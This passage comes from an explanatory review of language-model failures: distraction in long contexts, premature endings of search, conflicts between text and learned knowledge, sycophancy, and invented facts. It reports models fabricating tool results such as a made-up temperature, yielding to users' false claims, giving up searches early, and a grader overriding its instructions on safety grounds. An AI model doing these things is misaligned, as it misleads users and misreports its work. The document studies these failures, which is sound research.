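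Liu's attention measurements partly support the competition account. In more than 126,000 trials, the attention left on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, depending on the model. Length explained at most 8%. But when no statement contradicted the right one, attention explained only 2% to 10%. Liu didn't alter the attention, so these results don't show that it caused the errors.

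The five models in the retrieval test are very small by current standards, with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Four of them performed well with neutral text up to 4,000 tokens, but only Qwen2.5-1.5B was tested with it up to 32,000. Finding a code is also much easier than solving a problem. Du and colleagues' results with essays don't depend on masking or blank spaces, and Liu didn't test problem-solving with visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens. Length may therefore still impair reasoning even if it doesn't impair retrieval, as Liu accepts.

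In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) found evidence for both accounts. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with passages that didn't contain the answer, and varied how many of them were on the same topic as the question. In many of the tests, the first 10% of on-topic passages caused most of the decline in performance. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, they accounted for 58% of the total decline.

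The weighting formula explains this pattern. Suppose the right passage scores 9, an on-topic distractor scores 8 and a weak one scores 1. With 100 weak distractors, the right passage gets 97% of the attention. Its share falls to 21% if ten of the distractors are on-topic, and to 3% if all of them are. Replacing half of the 100 on-topic distractors with weak ones would raise its share only from 3% to 5%.

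By the same formula, deleting an on-topic passage should help about as much as replacing it with a weak one, because weak passages take so little attention. But Gao and colleagues found that filtering out distractors helped mainly because it shortened the context. Competition from on-topic passages can't easily explain this result, unless the supposedly weak passages competed too.

Newer and larger models seem less sensitive to context length and irrelevant text. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, used a test that scatters short facts about people's movements through passages from old books. Arjmandi cut contexts of up to 32,000 tokens to a quarter of their length, keeping every fact.

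| Model | Full context | Irrelevant text cut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% |

Only Sonnet and Haiku improved reliably after the cuts. The cuts shortened the input and removed irrelevant text at the same time, so it is unclear whether length or irrelevant text had hurt these models. Neither seems to have mattered much for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on this test, or on a second test that asked the models to trace connections in lists of up to about 200,000 tokens.

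The effect of shortening a context depends on what is removed. When Arjmandi cut the middle of each text, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92.1% to 30.8%, because the cut almost always removed some of the facts. A system that trims old material without checking its relevance can therefore do far more harm than keeping it would.

Du and colleagues had some success with a safer method for smaller models. They asked the model to recite the relevant facts, then solve the problem from the recitation alone. This works only if the recitation is complete. On school arithmetic problems accompanied by 26,250 tokens of essays, the method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

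### Long searches that end too early

When a model searches the web, every query, page and line of reasoning stays in its context, including failed attempts. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied how such searches end in four open-weight flagship models: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. Their context windows (the most text they can take in at once) hold about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens.

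Accuracy fell sharply as searches grew longer. In short searches, wrong answers were often confident. In long ones, the models mostly gave up or offered a wrong answer while admitting doubts, well before the context was full. Giving up may be the right choice if the answer can't be found, but here it was often premature. Even on questions that a model answered correctly in at least four of five attempts, the failed attempt often ended in one of these two ways.

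Xia and colleagues then told the models to continue, up to twice per search. The table shows the share of all searches in which a model gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer. All three tests require long searches, two on the web and one (BrowseComp-Plus) in a fixed collection of documents.

| Model | Test | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | BrowseComp | 58.2% | 57.8% |
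| GLM-4.7 | BrowseComp-Plus | 26.0% | 25.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | xbench-DeepSearch | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | BrowseComp | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | BrowseComp-Plus | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | xbench-DeepSearch | 20.4% | 20.2% |

Harder questions take longer to research, so longer searches would fail more often even if the context did no harm. Xia and colleagues therefore had a model label each step that made no progress or repeated a failed attempt. Among GLM-4.7's searches of similar length, those with a larger share of these steps were generally more likely to end inconclusively. This suggests that the record of failure makes the model less likely to keep searching, although questions that produce many failed steps may simply be harder.

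Changing the context worked much better than telling the model to continue. In one method, the main model hands parts of the search to helper agents and receives only summaries of their results, so most of the failed attempts never enter its context. On BrowseComp, this raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 35.0% to 54.0% and cut inconclusive endings from 53.4% to 6.4%. But the model also made more than twice as many searches and other tool calls, and 30.4% of its attempts now reached a limit without an answer. Some of the gain therefore came from longer searching, which the instruction to continue had failed to produce.

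## When the supplied text contradicts what the model has learned

A model can find the right fact in its context and still give a different answer, because it learned something else in training. Many researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" not just for this case but for three kinds of contradiction that Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, describe:

- Text against learned knowledge, as in the earlier example of a museum's new closing time.
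- Text against text, as when the museum's leaflet and its website give different times.
- Learned knowledge against itself, as when the training data contained several closing times and the model's answer changes with the wording of the question.

Training a model to handle one kind of conflict can make it worse at another. In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on conflicts between texts and on conflicts between a text and the model's memory, one after the other. When memory conflicts came last, the model scored 70.8 out of 100 on conflicts between texts and 77.3 on conflicts with memory. When they came first, it scored 79.7 and 69.2. Training on both together, with extra practice on whichever kind was producing the weaker training signal, raised the scores to 82.0 and 83.0.

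### Why early studies disagreed

Early experiments suggested that models favor what they have learned over the supplied text. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. Models often gave the original answer anyway, about 47% of the time according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026).

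*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of models' resistance to contradicting text to the crude way that text was made, by swapping one name for another. For example, a swap in a sentence about Washington gives "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT still named Washington D.C. as the capital, which the rest of the sentence supports. Most models accepted the wrong answer when given a fluent passage that ChatGPT had written to support it.

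They measured reliance on memory as

*M* = *f*ₘ / (*f*ₘ + *f*꜀)

where *f*ₘ is how often a model gives the answer it has learned and *f*꜀ is how often it gives the contrary one. With two contrary passages, *M* was between 1.7% and 15.8% for eight models from 2023 on one set of questions. When a passage supporting the learned answer replaced one of the two, *M* rose to between 43% and 65%.

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But a model with no preference would score 50%, so most of these models showed only a small bias on those questions. GPT-4 showed the bias more clearly, keeping its learned answer half the time even when two of three passages contradicted that answer.

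### The three-regime account

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata argued that the studies seem to contradict one another because they mix three situations, or regimes. A different factor should matter most in each:

- **Text alone.** The model sees a contrary text and a question. It should follow a coherent text however well it knows the fact.
- **Text against a stated answer.** The model's learned answer is also in play, for instance because the model has just given it. It should keep to well-known facts more often than to obscure ones.
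- **A prescribed source.** The task specifies whether to use the text or learned knowledge, and this should outweigh everything else.

The tests used 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, divided into three groups by how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. In the stated-answer test, the model first answered the question, and the next message said that a new source disagreed. In the prescribed-source test, 100 of the questions came with an instruction to use learned knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

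| Model | Text alone, obscure | Text alone, well known | After answering, obscure | After answering, well known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
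| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

With text alone, four models behaved as predicted, while Llama resisted on well-known facts. After answering, every model except Gemini clearly kept to well-known facts more often. In a regression, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views reduced the odds of switching by 31% to 40% (β between −0.38 and −0.50), though Gemini's result depends on how the analysis treats evasive answers. Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time.

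Jeripity Venkata didn't vary the coherence of the text, so the account's prediction about coherence rests on earlier studies. Once a model has stated its answer, that answer is also part of the context, so the test may partly measure a tendency to repeat earlier statements.

The boundary between the regimes is also unclear. When a single message reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer and gave the false sentence, the model followed the sentence 98.2% of the time. When the earlier answer appeared as a separate turn, the rate fell to 84.0%. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the reminder doesn't really make the model draw on what it has learned, but a theory is hard to refute when researchers assign experiments to regimes after seeing the results.

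Jeripity Venkata's treatment of long contexts is also inconsistent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models seldom fall back on memory when they receive many passages. Jeripity Venkata compares this result with a 2021 experiment and explains it by saying that the earlier experiment set the text against the model's memory, while the later one involved text alone. Elsewhere, however, Jeripity Venkata classes the 2021 experiment as involving text alone too.

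### What the GPT-5.2 result measures

The account also cites a fall in GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible text contradicted it. The figures match those in the original study, *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), but "accuracy" there means agreement with the model's own earlier answer.

The researchers kept only questions on which a model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternatives, which left 7,250 for GPT-5.2. They then asked GPT-5.2 each question again with a passage, and told it to ignore the passage and answer from its own belief. It repeated its earlier answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it, and 71.8% when an implausible passage contradicted it. One implausible claim was that a dance party had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

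The plausible passages came from existing collections of real, fact-checked material in which a question has more than one acceptable answer, so GPT-5.2 may have switched to answers that were also true. The fall shows that it often failed to follow the instruction, but not how often the text misled it.

The model also failed in the other direction. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with what it had learned. This weakens the claim that instructions outweigh everything else. GPT-5.5 did much better in Jeripity Venkata's test, but the contradictory text in that test was a single false sentence, and the prompt warned of errors.

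A model's learned knowledge can also distort its grading. In one case, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to check whether an answer matched a reference answer. The question was whether people can treat toothache at home, and the reference answer was "yes." The graded answer also said yes, but it repeated the supplied passage's advice to use motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

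### Attention heads that change roles

Some of the attention heads described in the previous section influence whether a model gives the learned answer or the one in the text. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) calls them memory heads and context heads and proposes that the two groups have mutually exclusive roles.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the roles of attention heads depend on the supplied text. They switched off individual heads in the small model Gemma-2b while it answered questions about capital cities. When a single false sentence contradicted what the model had learned, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer. When a coherent paragraph made the same kind of false claim, removing two of those heads, one at a time, lowered that probability by 0.17 and 0.13.

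Switching off more attention heads also did not always help more, even when switching off each one had helped individually. When the model was given a coherent false paragraph, the probability of the learned answer was 0.03. Switching off the most effective head raised it to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each head works on the output of earlier layers, so a change in one layer can alter what later heads do.

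Li, Chen and Tong selected attention heads whose effect was consistent across several kinds of conflict. They recorded these heads' output in one run of the model, then added scaled copies of it in a second run. This steered models towards either the supplied text or their learned knowledge more reliably than earlier methods, but someone still has to decide which source the model should use.

### What tips the balance

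In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open-weight models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They used 47,299 combinations of countries and false capitals, plus five other types of fact.

| Factor | Main result | Variation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Larger models kept to memory more often | The trend was stronger in some families than in others |
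| Frequency of the country's name | In 17 models, memory prevailed more often for common names | No effect in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B |
| Post-training | Reliance on memory rose by 21 points in Ministral-3 Instruct | It fell by 13 points in Qwen3 |
| Wording of the question | Reliance on memory changed by up to 95 points | The largest change was in Qwen3-14B |
| Coherent false passage | More answers followed the text | True of all 31 models |
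| Unrelated text before the question | Answers that followed the text rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B | They fell by up to 39 points in Ministral-3 |

Small models sometimes followed the text because they had no learned answer that conflicted with it. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the book authors without help. Frequency may have stopped mattering in the larger Qwen3 models because their training data, 120 times as large as Pythia's, covered even rare countries well. The researchers' measure of frequency may also poorly reflect what was in that data.

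The three-regime account predicts that familiarity with a fact should matter little when prompts present text alone, as these do. Familiarity mattered in more than half the models, although a bare claim that London is the capital of Poland is not a convincing text. The effect of wording is a bigger problem for any general theory, because the same model can appear to rely on the text or on its memory depending on how the experimenter phrases the question.

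### Which source the model should follow

Argentina were football's world champions from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. Fouilhé and colleagues use this as an example of outdated memory: a model trained before that final should accept a current report of the result. But models tend to be harder to correct where correction is most needed. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that a contrary text changed models' answers less for facts that change over time or are in dispute than for facts that never change.

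When a supplied document is false, a model asked about the world should instead rely on what it has learned. One passage in Xie and colleagues' experiments names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a government website as proof. A model asked for the actual capital should still answer Paris, but if the user asks which city the passage names, the right answer is Néma.

When a user asserts something false without evidence, the model should also keep to what it knows. But a user who contradicts the model can be right, as when a local resident mentions that a museum has changed its hours. The table shows how three simple rules would work for questions about the world.

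| Rule | Outdated memory, current document | True memory, false document | True memory, user's false assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the context | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Always keep to memory | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Follow documents but not users | Right | Wrong | Right |

No rule based only on the type of source can handle all three cases, because in both of the first two, a document contradicts the model's memory. The model also has to consider whether the fact could have changed since training, how reliable the document is, and whether the user is asking about the document or the world.

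If that doesn't resolve the contradiction, the model can report both answers and explain the disagreement. Models do this imperfectly. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two plausible passages that contradicted each other and asked for an answer reflecting both, it scored 59.7 out of 100.

Artificial tests can make the problem look more common than it is. According to Augenstein, the documents that real search systems retrieve rarely contradict what a model has learned, and models rarely reject that context.

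### Whether giving way to a user is updating

Sycophancy is a model's excessive agreement with its users, which researchers often attribute to training that rewards human approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that yielding to users on factual questions is part of a broader, mostly useful process of revising answers in response to new information. On this view, the model errs by giving too much weight to an unsupported assertion.

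One study tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on multiple-choice questions they had already answered correctly. Each prompt added a claim in favour of a wrong answer and attributed it to the user or another source. Experts, reference works and other apparently credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than users did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. When a user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

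Bayes' rule shows how much a disagreement should count in a simple case. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model assigns 90% probability to one, or odds of 9 to 1. An independent source that is right 80% of the time supports the other. That source is right four times as often as it is wrong, so the odds fall to 9 to 4, and the model should still assign its answer a 69% probability. If the source is right 95% of the time, the odds become 9 to 19, and the model should switch answers. The model seldom has these numbers in a real conversation, and Shapira and colleagues don't claim that models follow the rule.

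To test for approval-seeking, researchers told models that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The audience made little difference, but both prompts stated that the score depended only on correctness, which may have discouraged flattery. Training for approval could also have created a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user won't see the answer. Models did follow an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

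Models that resisted users' claims also tended to resist good information. In a test where half the claims were true and would have corrected the model, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the claim came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Prompts that warned against agreeing with users also made models less responsive to reliable sources.

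The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Setting 1,000 selected parameters to zero made these models give way to users less often, with little change in their general performance. It also made them less likely to accept corrections from credible sources. When the researchers selected parameters using only claims from such sources, about a third matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only part of their mechanism.

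### After the user withdraws the claim

A false claim remains in the context after the user takes it back. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured its lasting effect in seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence, then retracted it or asked the model to ignore it. The remaining effect is

Δ = *p*_after(*w*) − *p*_clean(*w*)

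where *p*_after(*w*) is the probability of the wrong answer *w* after the attempted repair, and *p*_clean(*w*) is its probability in a conversation that never contained the claim. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on one test, the average probability rose from 0.09 to 0.93 under pressure and fell only to 0.73 after a request to ignore the claim, so Δ was about 0.63.

Seven models and two tests gave 14 combinations. The table shows how many returned to normal.

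| Repair | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| Request to ignore the earlier claim | 2 of 14 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| Deletion of the conversation that contained the claim | 14 of 14 |

The standard for recovery was strict, so not every failure reflects a large effect. After a request to ignore the claim, Qwen2.5-14B failed to meet the standard on one test with a Δ of only 0.037. The conversations also contained the model's own replies, and some of the effect may come from the model staying consistent with them.

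Accuracy was 36.8% after a simple request to ignore the claim, and 92.9% when trusted evidence was added to the full conversation. But Shnaidman took this evidence from the tests' reference answers, so 92.9% is an upper limit on what a real search could achieve.

Newer evidence suggests that recovery from a false answer varies widely. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, pressed the model until it adopted a false answer, and then asked again. With the conversation still in context, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B was right in all 62 cases, while Llama 3.2 3B was right in only 24 of 300. In a more controlled comparison, Llama was right in 16 of 46 cases with the full conversation and 42 of 46 when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement remained.

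Six larger models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3.8 27B, did not generally benefit from starting a new conversation. Of the 87 times they adopted a false answer, they later answered correctly 79 times when the conversation was kept and 75 times when it was removed.

A model may stop repeating a user's false answer without recovering the correct one. In 126 cases from five smaller models, Dutta and colleagues kept the full conversation and told the model to disregard earlier claims. The models answered correctly in 68 cases, abstained or hedged in 36, and repeated the user's false answer in 20.

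## Inventing facts about the world

When a prompt contains neither a document nor a self-contained problem, a model can rely only on its learned knowledge. If that knowledge doesn't cover the question, the model can abstain or invent an answer. A reader can find an invented edge in a graph by checking the prompt, but needs an outside source to find an invented fact about the world.

### Inventions, honest errors and lies

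Suppose someone asks a model when a small museum opened, and it answers 1931 instead of 1913. If the model repeated a misprint from a guidebook in its training data, it made an honest error. If the training data never gave a date, the model invented one, probably because a year usually follows the words "opened in". The answer would be a lie only if the model had the right date available and gave another one to mislead.

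An honest error, an invented answer and a lie all look the same to the person who asked. An honest error tends to recur when the question is repeated, while an invented date often changes, although some inventions are stable too. Showing that an answer is a lie requires evidence of a purpose, such as the false answer appearing only when it serves some goal. Finding that the model gives the right date in another conversation isn't enough, because models also misstate facts they can recall elsewhere, even when the error serves no goal.

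Tests of factual knowledge don't separate these cases because they only check whether an answer matches a key. A "guess" in the results below can therefore also be a misprint that the model reproduced from its training text.

### Accuracy and guess rate

The two usual measures are

accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions

guess rate = wrong answers ÷ (all questions − right answers)

The table applies both measures to two imaginary models that each answer 1,000 questions.

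| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 500 |
| Wrong | 236 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 164 | 480 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Guess rate | 236 ÷ 400 = 59% | 20 ÷ 500 = 4% |
| Wrong answers among all answers given | 236 ÷ 836 = 28% | 20 ÷ 520 = 4% |

Model A gives more correct answers, but more than a quarter of its answers are false. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the models score equally when 600 − 236*c* = 500 − 20*c*, which gives *c* ≈ 0.46. Model B is therefore the better choice for someone to whom a false answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Many tests set *c* to zero, which rewards guessing.

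A model that abstains on every question has a guess rate of 0%, so a low guess rate alone doesn't show that a model performs well. A model can also have a high guess rate while giving few false answers. If it gives 900 right answers and 50 wrong ones and abstains 50 times, its guess rate is 50%, but it answers only 5% of the questions wrongly.

Press and blog reports often overlook this. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) writes that Google's model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, but the figure is a guess rate, the share of false answers among the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. Voss also mentions that the model answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it gives at most about 23 false answers per 1,000 questions, or 2.3%. The article compares the 4.2% with error rates of 3.3% to 7% for summaries. Those rates measure something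 else, since a model that summarises has the facts in front of it.

Ratios between guess rates are also easy to misread, because a guess rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) states that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as the open-weight model GLM-5.2, based on guess rates of 86% and 28%. If GPT-5.5 answered 60% of the questions correctly and GLM-5.2 answered 30% (hypothetical figures), GPT-5.5 would give 344 false answers per 1,000 questions and GLM-5.2 would give 196, so GPT-5.5 would give less than twice as many.

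### Current results on AA-Omniscience

The guess rates in both articles come from a test by the company Artificial Analysis, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models answer from learned knowledge, without documents or web search. The test uses questions that leading models found hard, so the results don't show how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis reports in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it dropped questions that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones, so scores are not directly comparable with those from the first version. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Partial answers count as failures but not as guesses.

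The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Models A and B above would score 36 and 48, so the model with less knowledge would score higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its maximum effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it did not answer 21% of the questions correctly, its guess rate must be about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

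The table also includes figures from two of the company's articles. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) provides those for Carbon at high effort and Claude Opus 5.5, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) provides those for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Effort | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | not stated | 8% |
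| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | about 57% (calculated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

The two figures for Gemini 4 Carbon come from different settings. More reasoning may have led the model to answer questions it would otherwise have abstained from, but part of the gap could come from the questions, because Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 only in October. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, ranks third because it seldom answers when it lacks the fact.

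Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it has the best net score because there are so few of these questions. It gives about 120 false answers per 1,000 questions, and roughly 13% of its answers are false.

Such a test could be less reliable if developers train on its published questions. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' net scores on public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points.

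Results from the first version of the test show how quickly these figures change. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones. A few days later, Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had taken the lead in both accuracy and net score, with a guess rate of 88%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in guess rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Most of that improvement therefore came from abstaining more. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is hard to compare with that 51% because the test version changed, though it looks like a partial reversal.

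### Longer answers and web search

AA-Omniscience tests single facts, whereas people often ask for explanations that contain dozens. *HalluHard* (2026) tests these longer answers in multi-turn conversations that start from 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims, and an automated judge retrieves the source and checks whether it supports the claim.

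Claude Opus 4.5 with web search performed best in the original study, so access to sources helped, but its hallucination rate was still about 30%. Models with web search still often cited real pages for claims that the pages didn't contain. These errors are failures of faithfulness to the source as well as of factuality, and a reader who only checks that the link works won't notice them.

The 30% is not comparable with any guess rate above because it comes from longer answers, a different grading method and a model that newer ones have since replaced.

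### Whether reasoning training increases invention

Reasoning models learn to write long traces mainly from problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. Researchers disagree about whether this training makes models invent more facts when they answer other kinds of questions.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training. The reasoning models hallucinated clearly more often on three tests. In two of them, another model judged whether the answers to questions were truthful. In the third, HaluEval, the model had to choose the correct one of two candidate answers.

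Li and Ng attribute the increase to reinforcement learning, but only two of their six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were trained with it on a large scale. The other four were distilled from R1's traces.

They also examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 didn't, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. This explains how R1 fails, but not whether it fails more often than V3 overall, because the sample leaves out questions that only R1 got right.

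Their mathematical explanation starts from a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. If an attempt is right with probability *p*, the average learning signal is proportional to *p*, and its variance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Relative to the square of the average, the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*) / *p*² = (1 − *p*) / *p*

This is 1 when *p* = 0.5 and 99 when *p* = 0.01. On hard questions, almost every attempt teaches the model nothing, and a rare success causes a large change in the model. The model has to keep trying varied outputs to find right answers, which according to Li and Ng raises the risk of false ones. A model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no signal to change it. The argument shows why this kind of training can leave false answers in place, but it explains less well why they should become more common than before.

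Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found more mixed results when they separated three ways of making a reasoning model. Developers can train the model on example traces and then use reinforcement learning (the full pipeline), or use either stage alone. The table shows the accuracy of some of their model pairs on two sets of factual questions, before and after reasoning training. For Qwen3-32B, it compares the same model with reasoning off and on.

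| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Full pipeline | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Example traces only | Llama-3.1-8B → distilled version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
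| Example traces only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models from the full pipeline improved on both sets, while models with only one stage mostly got worse. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline generally reduces hallucination.

Their figures measure accuracy, however, and a model can become more accurate while inventing more. Suppose that out of 100 SimpleQA questions, V3 answered 24 correctly and abstained on 30, while R1 answered 29 correctly and abstained on 10 (the abstention counts are hypothetical). V3 would have given 46 false answers and R1 61. Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more invention either, because a model that never reaches an answer loses accuracy without inventing anything. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only with reinforcement learning tended to get stuck in repetition or to give a final answer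 that didn't match their reasoning.

The two studies found opposite results for the DeepSeek pair. Both can be right, because recalling a name for SimpleQA is a different task from judging two candidate answers or avoiding a popular misconception. In their January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues wrote that growing evidence suggested reasoning models hallucinate more, but that the effect of the full pipeline was still disputed.

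Evidence on abstention suggests that reasoning training makes models invent facts more often. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 20 datasets on which reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models. The reduction is consistent with results on questions with missing conditions, where most reasoning models also abstained less often than models without a reasoning trace.

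### Invented tool use

Many models can call tools, which are outside programs such as a calculator or a weather service. A model invents tool use when it calls a tool that doesn't exist or claims a result from one. For example, if a user asks for tomorrow's weather and the model has no weather service, it could call one anyway and report a made-up temperature. It should instead tell the user that the service is unavailable.

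Ravikumar describes a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues that tested models in two situations, one with no tools and one with only a tool unsuited to the task. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made the models invent tool use more often, and the rate rose along with their reward. This happened even when the training consisted of school arithmetic problems without tools.

Ravikumar's explanation is that arithmetic training teaches the model a general policy of always answering, because declining never earns a reward, and the model then answers requests it should decline. But Yin and colleagues found that invented tool use also rose when they only switched reasoning on through the prompt, with no further training, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Writing a long trace may therefore contribute to invention by itself.

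Instructions in the prompt reduced invented tool use only slightly. Training the model to prefer good responses over bad ones also reduced it, but made the model less useful.

Other results suggest that the content of the training matters. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary reinforcement learning to three small models and measured them on three hallucination tests. For these tests, they trained the models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which ask for facts about the world, rather than on mathematics. All nine scores improved. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 45.9 to 54.5 on TruthfulQA, one of the tests on which Li and Ng had found reasoning models to be worse. Improvement was to be expected on the one test that was also drawn from HotpotQA, but scores also rose on the two that weren't.

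Li and Ng's own remedy goes further by checking every sentence of the trace against supplied evidence and rewarding the sentences that the evidence supports. They report fewer hallucinations and better performance in mathematics in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Hu and colleagues repeated the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on HaluEval (73.4 versus 69.8) but lower on TruthfulQA (49.1 versus 54.5).

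Reasoning training thus seems able to make models invent facts more or less often, depending on which answers earn a reward. Guess rates on AA-Omniscience also range from 4% to 59% among models that reason before answering, which suggests that reasoning does not make frequent invention unavoidable.

### Misstating known facts

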